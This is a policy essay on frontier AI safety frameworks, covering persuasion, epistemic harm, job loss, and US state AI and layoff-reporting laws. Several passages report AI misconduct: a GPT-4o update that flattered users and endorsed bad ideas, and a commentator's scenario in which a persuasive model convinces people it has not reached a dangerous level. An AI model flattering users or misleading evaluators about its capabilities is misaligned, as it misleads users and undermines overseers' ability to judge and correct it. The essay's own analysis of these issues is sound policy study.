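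*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will deal with persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The company also supported state bills on labeling AI-generated content. This approach is similar to the argument that other laws can handle such harms, although most of these measures are company policies.

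OpenAI's restrictions and investigations target people who misuse the product. OpenAI can close a propagandist's account, but nobody breaks a rule when millions of people gradually stop checking what a chatbot tells them. The new framework also doesn't allow any persuasion score to delay a release.

### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

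- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage".
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of about 2021.
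- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a source in a footnote. AGORA's archive entry, *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, dates that framework to February 3, 2025, ten weeks before OpenAI's. OpenAI's fifth criterion borrows most clearly from it.

Meta's list shows how flexible the criteria can be. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts six catastrophic outcomes, all in cybersecurity or chemical and biological risks. One of the six, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, is widespread economic damage to individuals or companies through large-scale fraud and scams. This harm is diffuse because it can consist of many separate thefts over a long period. Meta could argue that each victim feels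 the loss at once and rarely gets the money back. But if immediate harm to each victim is enough, a worker who loses a job to software meets the same test.

### Slow harms under the five criteria

OpenAI did not explain how persuasion fails its criteria, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also criticizes. The table applies those criteria to three cases: a propagandist using a model to swing a national election, gradual epistemic harm (people becoming worse at judging evidence as they rely on chatbots for years), and mass job loss.

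| Criterion | Swung election | Gradual epistemic harm | Mass job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | In outline | Yes |
| Measurable | Largely | Partly | Largely |
| Severe | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if lost wages count |
| Net new | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Arguably | Disputed | Probably not |

Job loss can easily meet the severity criterion. If four million people lose jobs that paid $50,000 a year, they lose $200 billion in wages in the first year. OpenAI's definition uses the term "economic damage", where California's SB 53 uses "property", and it has no single-incident rule. Some of the lost wages may turn into profits or lower prices, which would make the net damage to the economy smaller, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether it means net damage. Still, its threshold could include job loss, so something else in the framework must exclude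 it.

Measurability is not a convincing reason for exclusion, because the criterion concerns only the *potential* for harm. A developer can test how much of an office job a model can do, but can't predict how many employers will then dismiss staff. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons have the same limit, because they measure how much a model helps a novice and not how many novices will try to make a weapon.

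The net-new criterion does not exclude job loss either, since no employer in 2021 could buy an agent that does most of an office worker's tasks. The fifth criterion is the main reason job loss is excluded. Mass unemployment would take months or years to develop, and governments have remedies such as benefits, retraining and taxes. Whether these remedies count as "feasible" is less clear, since a government may know what to do but be unable to pass the legislation.

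Gradual epistemic harm is hard to fit to the earlier criteria on the list. Everyday use of AI would weaken people's habits of checking information, which would lead to worse public decisions, but that last step is hard to trace. The damage could kill people, for example if many refused a vaccine during an epidemic. But there is no natural way to put a monetary value on it, and OpenAI counts only deaths, injuries and economic losses.

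A swung election, the kind of harm OpenAI used to illustrate its own "high" level, arguably meets the fifth criterion. Voters feel the result immediately, and a country usually can't rerun an election because a chatbot changed people's minds. The harm may not meet the severity criterion, because the loss of a fair election is neither a death nor a financial loss. OpenAI seems to have had severity in mind, since just before excluding persuasion it wrote that the framework covers risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms."

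OpenAI was more flexible about AI self-improvement. It justified tracking this capability by arguing that a rapid acceleration would be hard to follow and could have severe, "hard-to-predict" consequences, and it called the risk "potentially irremediable". Someone worried about mass persuasion could make much the same argument. The difference may be speed, since OpenAI fears that self-improvement would happen too fast for it to oversee its models.

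### Correcting a harm as it unfolds

There is a good argument for the fifth criterion. Preparing for a harm in advance costs money and delays useful products, and the preparations may turn out to be wrong. Preparing for an engineered pathogen is still worthwhile, because thousands of people could die before anyone learned from the first mistake. If a harm builds up over years, people can look for early signs, measure it and adjust their response. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) singles out fast or irreversible harms for similar reasons.

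Ten days after OpenAI published version 2, it updated GPT-4o in a way that made the chatbot flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Users complained, and within days OpenAI began to withdraw the update. The company could correct the problem after release, as defenders of the criterion would expect. But its tests before release had missed the problem, although some testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The change was also abrupt enough for users to notice, and they might not have noticed it if it had been spread over three years.

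In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out of the framework. But he argues that persuasion may be different, because its victims could be persuaded not to stop it. A model at OpenAI's old critical level could presumably convince people that it was not at that level. He thinks this problem starts well below the critical level.

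His objection is strongest if one model, or several with the same slant, reaches most of the population. Where there are competing models, opposition parties and independent newspapers, somebody who has not been persuaded can still raise the alarm. The objection applies less well to current models, whose measured effects on opinion are far from total. But OpenAI wrote its framework to prepare for capabilities that models do not yet have, so the limits of current models are a poor reason to stop testing.

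*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, reports other reactions. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. A test that reports only an average effect would miss these differences. Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organization that fights manipulated content, called the decision a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive.

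Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about companies giving risks a lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on them. Persuasion had already reached a medium score, which fits her concern, but the timing doesn't show that OpenAI dropped the category to avoid a high score. The company kept biology and cybersecurity, where it also expected its models to become dangerous soon.

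An AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision. He said persuasion is more ambiguous than weapons or hacking and difficult to evaluate before release, so it was reasonable to rely on OpenAI's terms of service. These difficulties are a reason to study persuasion further, and OpenAI had just created its research categories for capabilities it couldn't yet measure rigorously. Mowshowitz thought persuasion at least belonged among them.

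### What the persuasion experiments measured

The largest experiments on AI persuasion were published in *Science* eight months after OpenAI's decision, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), some of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared these participants' later ratings with those of a control group.

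The most persuasive setup moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person and using larger models had smaller effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

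A second team tested persuasion during real election campaigns. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a model two months before the 2024 election. The model supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

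So persuasion can be measured, contrary to the anonymous researcher's suggestion, though each test needs many human participants. The effects are large enough to matter in a close election if they carry over to real campaigns. They may not, because the participants were paid to read and reply, while most voters can stop reading. Rival campaigns would also use the technology, and some of their effects would cancel out. An effect that keeps over a third of its strength for a month could last until polling day, but it is little evidence of what people will believe in five years.

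Persuasion can also be beneficial. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT, published in 2024, in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. Participants' belief in their chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A threshold based only on persuasive power would therefore also catch a model that was good at correcting false beliefs. A developer would need to measure accuracy as well, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

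### What the experiments on reliance measured

A model can also damage people's reasoning without trying to persuade them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey who were practicing mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot, others used a tutoring version that gave hints designed by teachers, and a control group used neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutoring version raised them by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as it.

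*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect in adults. In an experiment published by Anthropic, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time. Developers who asked it for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

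Both experiments show a measurable loss of learning, and 17 percent is a large loss on a mathematics exam. Neither shows lasting damage, because both tested people soon after the task. The Turkish results also partly support OpenAI on the fifth criterion, since a different design removed most of the harm. But the loss is visible only when a student takes an exam without AI, and adults who use chatbots to think about politics or their health rarely take such a test.

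Critics describe gradual epistemic harm as something that would affect a whole society over many years. Trials like these can't establish such harm, because researchers have no comparable society without chatbots to use as a control group. The trials support parts of the causal pathway by showing that models can change beliefs, sometimes with false claims, and that some ways of using them reduce learning. They don't show that these effects together lead to worse public decisions, let alone thousands of deaths.

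### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its framework. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that DeepMind was the only one of 12 developers to cover manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The same review criticized DeepMind for never defining the "severe harm" that its thresholds refer to. The lack of a definition leaves more room to include harms that cause no deaths, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a model has reached a threshold.

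DeepMind's researchers have since tried to build the missing test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. When prompted to manipulate, the model tested could change participants' beliefs and behavior. The results differed between topics and countries, and how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. A developer therefore can't measure the risk just by counting manipulative sentences in a transcript, or assume that a result on public policy in Britain applies to finance in India. This makes a threshold harder to set, but the experiments show that a company can collect relevant evidence before release.

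Anthropic's framework was closer to OpenAI's. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists version 2.2, from 2025, which set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could pose risks, but it left persuasion out because it considered the capability too poorly understood, a reason that further research could remove.

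Anthropic studies some society-wide harms outside its framework, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Another study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), used an automated method to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300. This is rare for any one person, but 100 million conversations would include about 77,000 such cases. The study measured potential and could not confirm what users went on to believe. It shows that a developer can monitor a diffuse harm after release, when the number of users is known.

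Meta, which first used the fifth criterion, has changed its list of risks but still leaves out manipulation. The second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

### OpenAI's 2026 revisions

Because of European law, OpenAI addressed persuasion again in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company wrote this document to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its own policy. The new framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets three tiers of danger for each of the other three but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

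This seems inconsistent with the EU Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four risks. The published document is only a summary, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may go further. OpenAI describes manipulation mainly as coordinated campaigns such as election interference, so its definition, like the Code's, leaves out a gradual loss of judgment among ordinary users.

OpenAI separates other society-wide harms from frontier model safety. Its June 2026 public policy agenda puts workforce transition and deepfakes in a different section, titled "AI resilience in a changing world" (OpenAI, 2026).

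In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the announcement followed the Hugging Face break-in and signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger monitoring, more alignment research and tighter security during training, but does not mention the five criteria or persuasion.

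The criteria still appear to be in place. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework behind that rating. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

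In August, partly because of Astra's possible rating in cybersecurity, a tracked category, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Under the current criteria, a model's ability to swing an election would not give it a rating that could lead to a similar pause.

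## Job loss and inequality as a test of what a threshold can capture

OpenAI's criteria exclude job loss mainly because it happens slowly and governments have ways to respond to it. A legislature that disagreed could include job loss in its definition of catastrophic risk and set a numerical threshold, like California's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Applying it would require counting the lost jobs and working out how many of them AI had caused. The studies published in 2026 count lost jobs fairly well but provide much less evidence about the causes.

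### Fewer young people hired

The most detailed American evidence comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how easily a language model could automate their tasks, and compared each group's employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

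Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed occupations grew by about 4 percent, so there was no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

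Most of the gap comes from hiring. Young people in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, but firms hired fewer of them. The people who lose out are therefore mostly those who never got a job, and many of them cannot know whether AI played a part.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on Claude usage to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers.

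French records show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

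Any job losses may also fall unevenly between men and women. Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, reports that women hold nearly 63 percent of the 4.5 million jobs in France most exposed to AI, compared with 49.5 percent of all jobs. Exposed workers won't necessarily lose their jobs, though, since AI can also make them more productive.

### Why the results differ, and what they can attribute to AI

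Fortune (2026) describes a more reassuring analysis by Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, who saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, and there was roughly one job opening for every unemployed person. His finding is compatible with the ADP results, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of that sample and large job losses among them hardly change the total.

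The French comparison of firms can miss job losses caused by AI. If a firm that uses AI takes customers from one that doesn't, the jobs disappear at the firm without AI, and the comparison makes AI look harmless. Firms that adopt AI may also have already been growing faster. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and few firms used it heavily.

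Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused, and their checks support that caution. In a simple comparison, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. The gap shrank to 9 points when they controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation. When they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

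It is hard to know which of these figures to use. AI may be hurting graduates' employment because it is good at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. But exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer jobs, which is evidence for a real AI effect.

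The choice of statistical method could therefore decide whether a legal threshold applies. A rule triggered by a 10-point shortfall would cover young workers under the simple comparison but not under the adjusted one.

Asking employers is easier, but their answers depend on who asks. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports a count by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements. American employers attributed 142,393 job cuts (21 percent of the total) to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. In New York, where the official layoff notice has included a question about AI since 2025, no employer had cited AI after a year. Employers may see an advantage in telling investors that AI is making the business leaner, but none in telling the state labor department.

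### From a count to a legal threshold

If a legislature accepted the Challenger count anyway, the cuts would represent about $7.1 billion in yearly pay at $50,000 a job. That would far exceed SB 53's financial threshold if wages counted as property.

It is harder to decide which developer should answer for the losses. If employers cut 120,000 jobs using models from four companies, and each company's model accounts for 30,000, none of the four reaches a threshold of 100,000 jobs per model. The legislature could count all 120,000 against each developer, but then each would answer for its competitors' sales, and holding back its own model might not bring the total below the threshold, because employers could switch to a competitor's. That makes the job losses a structural harm in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

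The single-incident rule is useful in practice because it limits the definition to sudden events, whose causes are relatively easy to prove. In its research on labor markets, Anthropic points out that causes are easier to establish when effects are large and sudden. For example, the reason unemployment jumped in the first weeks of the pandemic was clear without sophisticated statistics. But ease of proof is a poor guide to how bad a harm is, and a legislature that relies on it will tend to overlook slow harms of any size.

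Some people would also deny that a shift in income is a harm. When a shop loses customers to a cheaper rival, its owner is worse off and its former customers are better off, and the law doesn't usually treat the owner's loss as damage. An employer who buys software instead of hiring a clerk could make the same argument. The argument is less convincing on a large scale, because a million clerks who lose the same kind of job within a few years will be competing for the same alternatives, whereas one shopkeeper can find other work.

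### When output rises and one group loses

A hypothetical economy has 11 million workers, one million of them clerks. Over three years, AI takes over much of the clerks' work, and 400,000 of them lose their jobs and don't find new ones. Everyone else gains from cheaper services and higher profits. The table shows yearly income in billions of dollars.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
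| Clerks (1 million, at $50,000 each) | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| Other workers (10 million, at $55,000 each) | 550 | 561 | +11 |
| Owners of businesses | 400 | 459 | +59 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,050 | +50 |

A rule that counts only aggregate loss does not cover this case, because total income has risen by 5 percent. It would not cover the case even if all one million clerks lost their jobs, because total income would still be $20 billion higher than before if the other figures were unchanged.

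If the legislature counted losses without subtracting gains, the clerks' $20 billion would easily pass a $1 billion threshold. But 20,000 lost jobs at $50,000 each also add up to $1 billion, and an economy of this size might lose that many in an ordinary year as firms close and customers change their habits. A threshold low enough to catch the clerks' losses early could therefore also be passed in a year when nothing unusual happened.

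Another option is to measure the pay of particular groups, but the result depends on how the groups are drawn. In the example, clerks lost 40 percent of their pay, while workers as a whole lost 1.5 percent. The same problem arises with the ADP data. Employment rose 6 percent for workers of all ages, but it fell 2 percent for those aged 22 to 25 and 11 percent for workers of that age in exposed occupations. Someone could therefore make AI look harmless by choosing the widest group, or make it look like a crisis by choosing the narrowest.

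Economists who study inequality often look at labor's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners. In the example, it falls from 60 percent to about 56 percent, a shift that can't be seen in total output. Labor's share can also fall while every worker's pay rises, if profits rise faster, and people will disagree about whether that is a harm. It also wouldn't show that the losses fell on clerks.

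The government in this example could tax $20 billion of the extra profits and pay it to the clerks who lost their jobs, which would restore their incomes but not their work. How badly they fare therefore depends partly on tax and benefit policy, which no developer controls. This is probably the best argument for keeping job loss out of a developer's catastrophic-risk duties, but it is much less comforting if nobody expects the government to make the transfer.

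### Monitoring instead of excluding

Critics reply that governments should monitor harms that are hard to attribute, as *The Human Utility Factor* recommends, and not simply exclude them. In an analysis of a bill on layoff notices, California Assembly staff wrote that policymakers lacked reliable data on when, where and how automation contributes to layoffs. The evidence is likely to stay weak if lawmakers treat its weakness as a reason not to require data.

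In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they don't know whether the AI employment gap for young workers will widen, stabilize or reverse, and give this uncertainty as one reason to measure it continuously. They plan to update their main results every month. Starting early also helps, because researchers need figures from before a change to show that it happened.

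The critics are right that a government can collect data without first proving causation. But it can do so under a separate reporting law, so their argument doesn't show that job loss belongs in the definition of catastrophic risk. Several states and members of Congress have pursued such laws.

| Measure | What sets it off | What the employer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | The end of each quarter | Report layoffs, hires, unfilled positions and retraining due to AI | Introduced in the Senate in November 2025 and the House in June 2026 |
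| California SB 951 | A mass layoff, relocation or termination caused by AI | Give advance notice | Signed in September 2026; takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York layoff notice | A layoff large enough to require notice | State whether AI was a reason | In use since 2025 |
| New York AI reporting bill | March 1 each year | Report AI's effects on staffing and hiring | Passed in June 2026; still unsigned in early September |
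| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | A layoff large enough to require notice | State whether AI or other technology was a reason | In effect since October 2026 |

These measures produce information that the public and legislators can use or ignore, but none of them would stop a layoff or delay the release of a model.

The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), comes from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat. It would give publicly traded companies and federal agencies 30 days after each quarter to report. The Labor Department would publish the results a month later and analyze the net effect twice a year, looking at hires as well as layoffs. It would also decide which privately held companies have to take part. The bill has no penalty for failing to report. It went to the Senate committee that handles labor matters, and Giella still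 listed it as pending on December 3, 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

All of these measures rely on the employer, who has an interest in the answer, to say what AI caused. The federal bill counts job losses "substantially due" to AI but doesn't define the phrase. An early version of California's SB 951, as the law firm Ogletree described it, covered cuts caused "in whole or primarily" by automation and applied to as few as 25 workers. By late June, according to Thomson Reuters (2026), the bill covered layoffs of 50 or more workers "caused in whole" by automation. Under the June wording, a company that dismissed 500 people mainly because of AI, but partly because sales had fallen, would have owed no special notice. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) records that the bill became law on September 30. California's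 labor department must publish a quarterly summary of the notices and study AI's effects on hiring.

A more basic weakness of layoff notices is that they cover only layoffs, while the American and French studies both found that the change is happening mainly through hiring. A firm that stops recruiting trainees but dismisses nobody has no notice to send, which may partly explain New York's empty record. The study that California's law requires might help.

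The federal bill does better by covering positions that an employer decides not to refill because of AI. But it counts a position only if somebody held it in the previous quarter, so a growing company that would once have created 200 junior jobs and now creates none would have nothing to report.

New York's reporting bill also covers unfilled positions. 林 (2026) reports in *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規* that it applies to publicly traded companies and to businesses with more than 50 employees, and that employers who ignore it could pay up to $500 a day after a 90-day grace period. As of September 4, legislators were still pressing Governor Hochul to sign it (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

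### Triggers that ignore the cause

A government can avoid the attribution problem by responding to unemployment whatever its cause. Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced such a bill in October 2026. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, up from the current standard maximum of 26. Wyden presented the bill as preparation for AI, but nobody would have to show that AI had caused a particular worker's job loss.

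Senator Mark Kelly's bill, which he had introduced by September 2026, avoids attribution in another way, by raising money from the industry as a whole. According to endorsements in his office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), it would tax large technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net.

Anthropic proposed a more elaborate set of triggers in June 2026, alongside a separate plan for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names four such risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. For these, the company wants the government to have the power to block a model's release. Job loss is not on the list. It has its own framework, in which Anthropic (2026) ties the government's response mainly to the unemployment rate:

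- **Around 5 percent:** prepare, with training grants, insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, and investment accounts that would eventually cover all working-age adults.
- **Around 10 percent:** extend unemployment benefits automatically and give extra help to the industries that are losing jobs fastest.
- **Above any historical peak:** replace lost income for long periods and find new sources of tax, possibly including a levy on AI use. Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for this case.

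At 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to manage the pace of displacement if the economy could not adapt fast enough. It wants these to apply to everyone, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Anthropic leaves job loss off its list of catastrophic risks, but it has still suggested an unemployment level at which governments should consider slowing the adoption of AI. This is evidence that people can write a threshold for a slow harm. But the threshold applies to a whole economy, so developers could not use it to decide which model to hold back.

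The framework is a proposal and doesn't bind Anthropic. The company also wants governments to require AI developers, including itself, to report on how customers use their models and what happens to the workforce. Anthropic has separately committed $200 million to research on possible policies and $150 million to a fellowship program for people early in their careers.

In its policy agenda, also from June 2026, OpenAI supports California's and New York's frontier AI laws for catastrophic risk. For workers, it supports "workforce transparency measures" and is committed to working on safety nets that adapt to conditions. An earlier OpenAI paper went further, proposing benefits that expand automatically when disruption from AI crosses preset thresholds, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*. Such a trigger raises the attribution problem again,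 because someone has to decide how much of the disruption AI caused. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June 9, the company had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing candidates for research grants.

National unemployment is easy to measure, but it can stay fairly low even when one group loses many jobs. If unemployment in the imaginary economy started at 4.2 percent, the loss of 400,000 clerks' jobs would raise it to about 7.7 percent. That is below Wyden's trigger and Anthropic's 10 percent level, even though four in ten clerks would have lost their jobs. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, underemployment, labor force participation, and labor's share of income, but it doesn't propose trigger levels for them.

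A legislature could instead tie extra help to the employment of a particular group, using figures like those that Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish. If the trigger were a 15 percent shortfall in employment, young workers in occupations exposed to AI would have qualified in July 2025. By June 2026 their shortfall was 19 percent, while national unemployment was 4.2 percent.

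## Discrimination and workplace laws as the other route

Unemployment benefits and layoff notices respond to job loss without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. Defenders of narrow definitions similarly want to leave most of the excluded harms to employment, civil rights, privacy or consumer law. In Europe, the drafters of the Code of Practice named the laws they had in mind, and critics found gaps in each. American defenders are usually less specific, but legislators in Colorado and California have written bills to address these harms, and what happens to those bills is a fair test of the argument.

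### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to enact a comprehensive AI law. SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care or education. Developers and deployers (the organizations that use a system to make decisions) had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The term included unintended effects, so it could apply to a hiring tool that unlawfully disadvantaged older applicants by accident.

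Colorado's law would have covered a hypothetical biased model that wrongly rejects a million job applicants, a case that falls outside California's SB 53. The Colorado law had no threshold of deaths or losses, and its duties applied before the software rejected anyone.

The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", according to the privacy advocacy group EPIC (2026), and CFO Dive reports that he and other state officials worried about innovation and competition. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in their regular 2025 session. Polis then called a special session, partly to consider changes, and the start date moved from February to June 30, 2026.

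In the spring of 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then confirmed he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the new law to a bipartisan committee and to wider concern about overregulation. As evidence of that concern, it cites the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its AI Act.

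| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | High-risk AI systems | Automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None |
| Impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Main remaining duties | Risk management, notices, appeals | Notices, record-keeping, human review |
| Start | Never took effect | January 1, 2027 |

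PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. This is partly right, since a rejected applicant will be able to learn that software played a part and ask a person to review the decision. But the new law also removes the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out, and CFO Dive found that it no longer mentions algorithmic discrimination. Human review can correct one bad decision, but it is much less likely to reveal that a tool rejects older people more often than younger ones. Finding that pattern requires comparing results for whole groups, which is the purpose of an impact assessment.

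Neither law is in force yet. The replacement will start on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Until then, an applicant in Colorado who is denied a job because of biased software has to rely on general discrimination law, as before 2024.

Enforcement may also be light at first, since Weiser's department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise doesn't bind the state and asks for a delay of at least twelve months. EPIC and two other consumer groups have asked the department for stronger rules.

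### California's 2025 session

California's legislators passed SB 53 in September 2025. During the same session, they considered four other bills on harms that SB 53 leaves out. Governor Newsom vetoed two and signed one, and the fourth bill's author postponed it.

SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. It would also have required them to give employees and job applicants written notice of how they used AI in employment decisions. Newsom vetoed it on October 13, two weeks after he signed SB 53. In his veto message, which Ogletree quotes, he agreed that unregulated use of these systems could harm workers but objected to "overly broad restrictions". He also criticized "unfocused notification requirements", which, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains, would have applied even to basic scheduling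 software. In *Veto Request*, a letter to Newsom, state senator Choi (2025) had made a similar complaint about low-risk tools.

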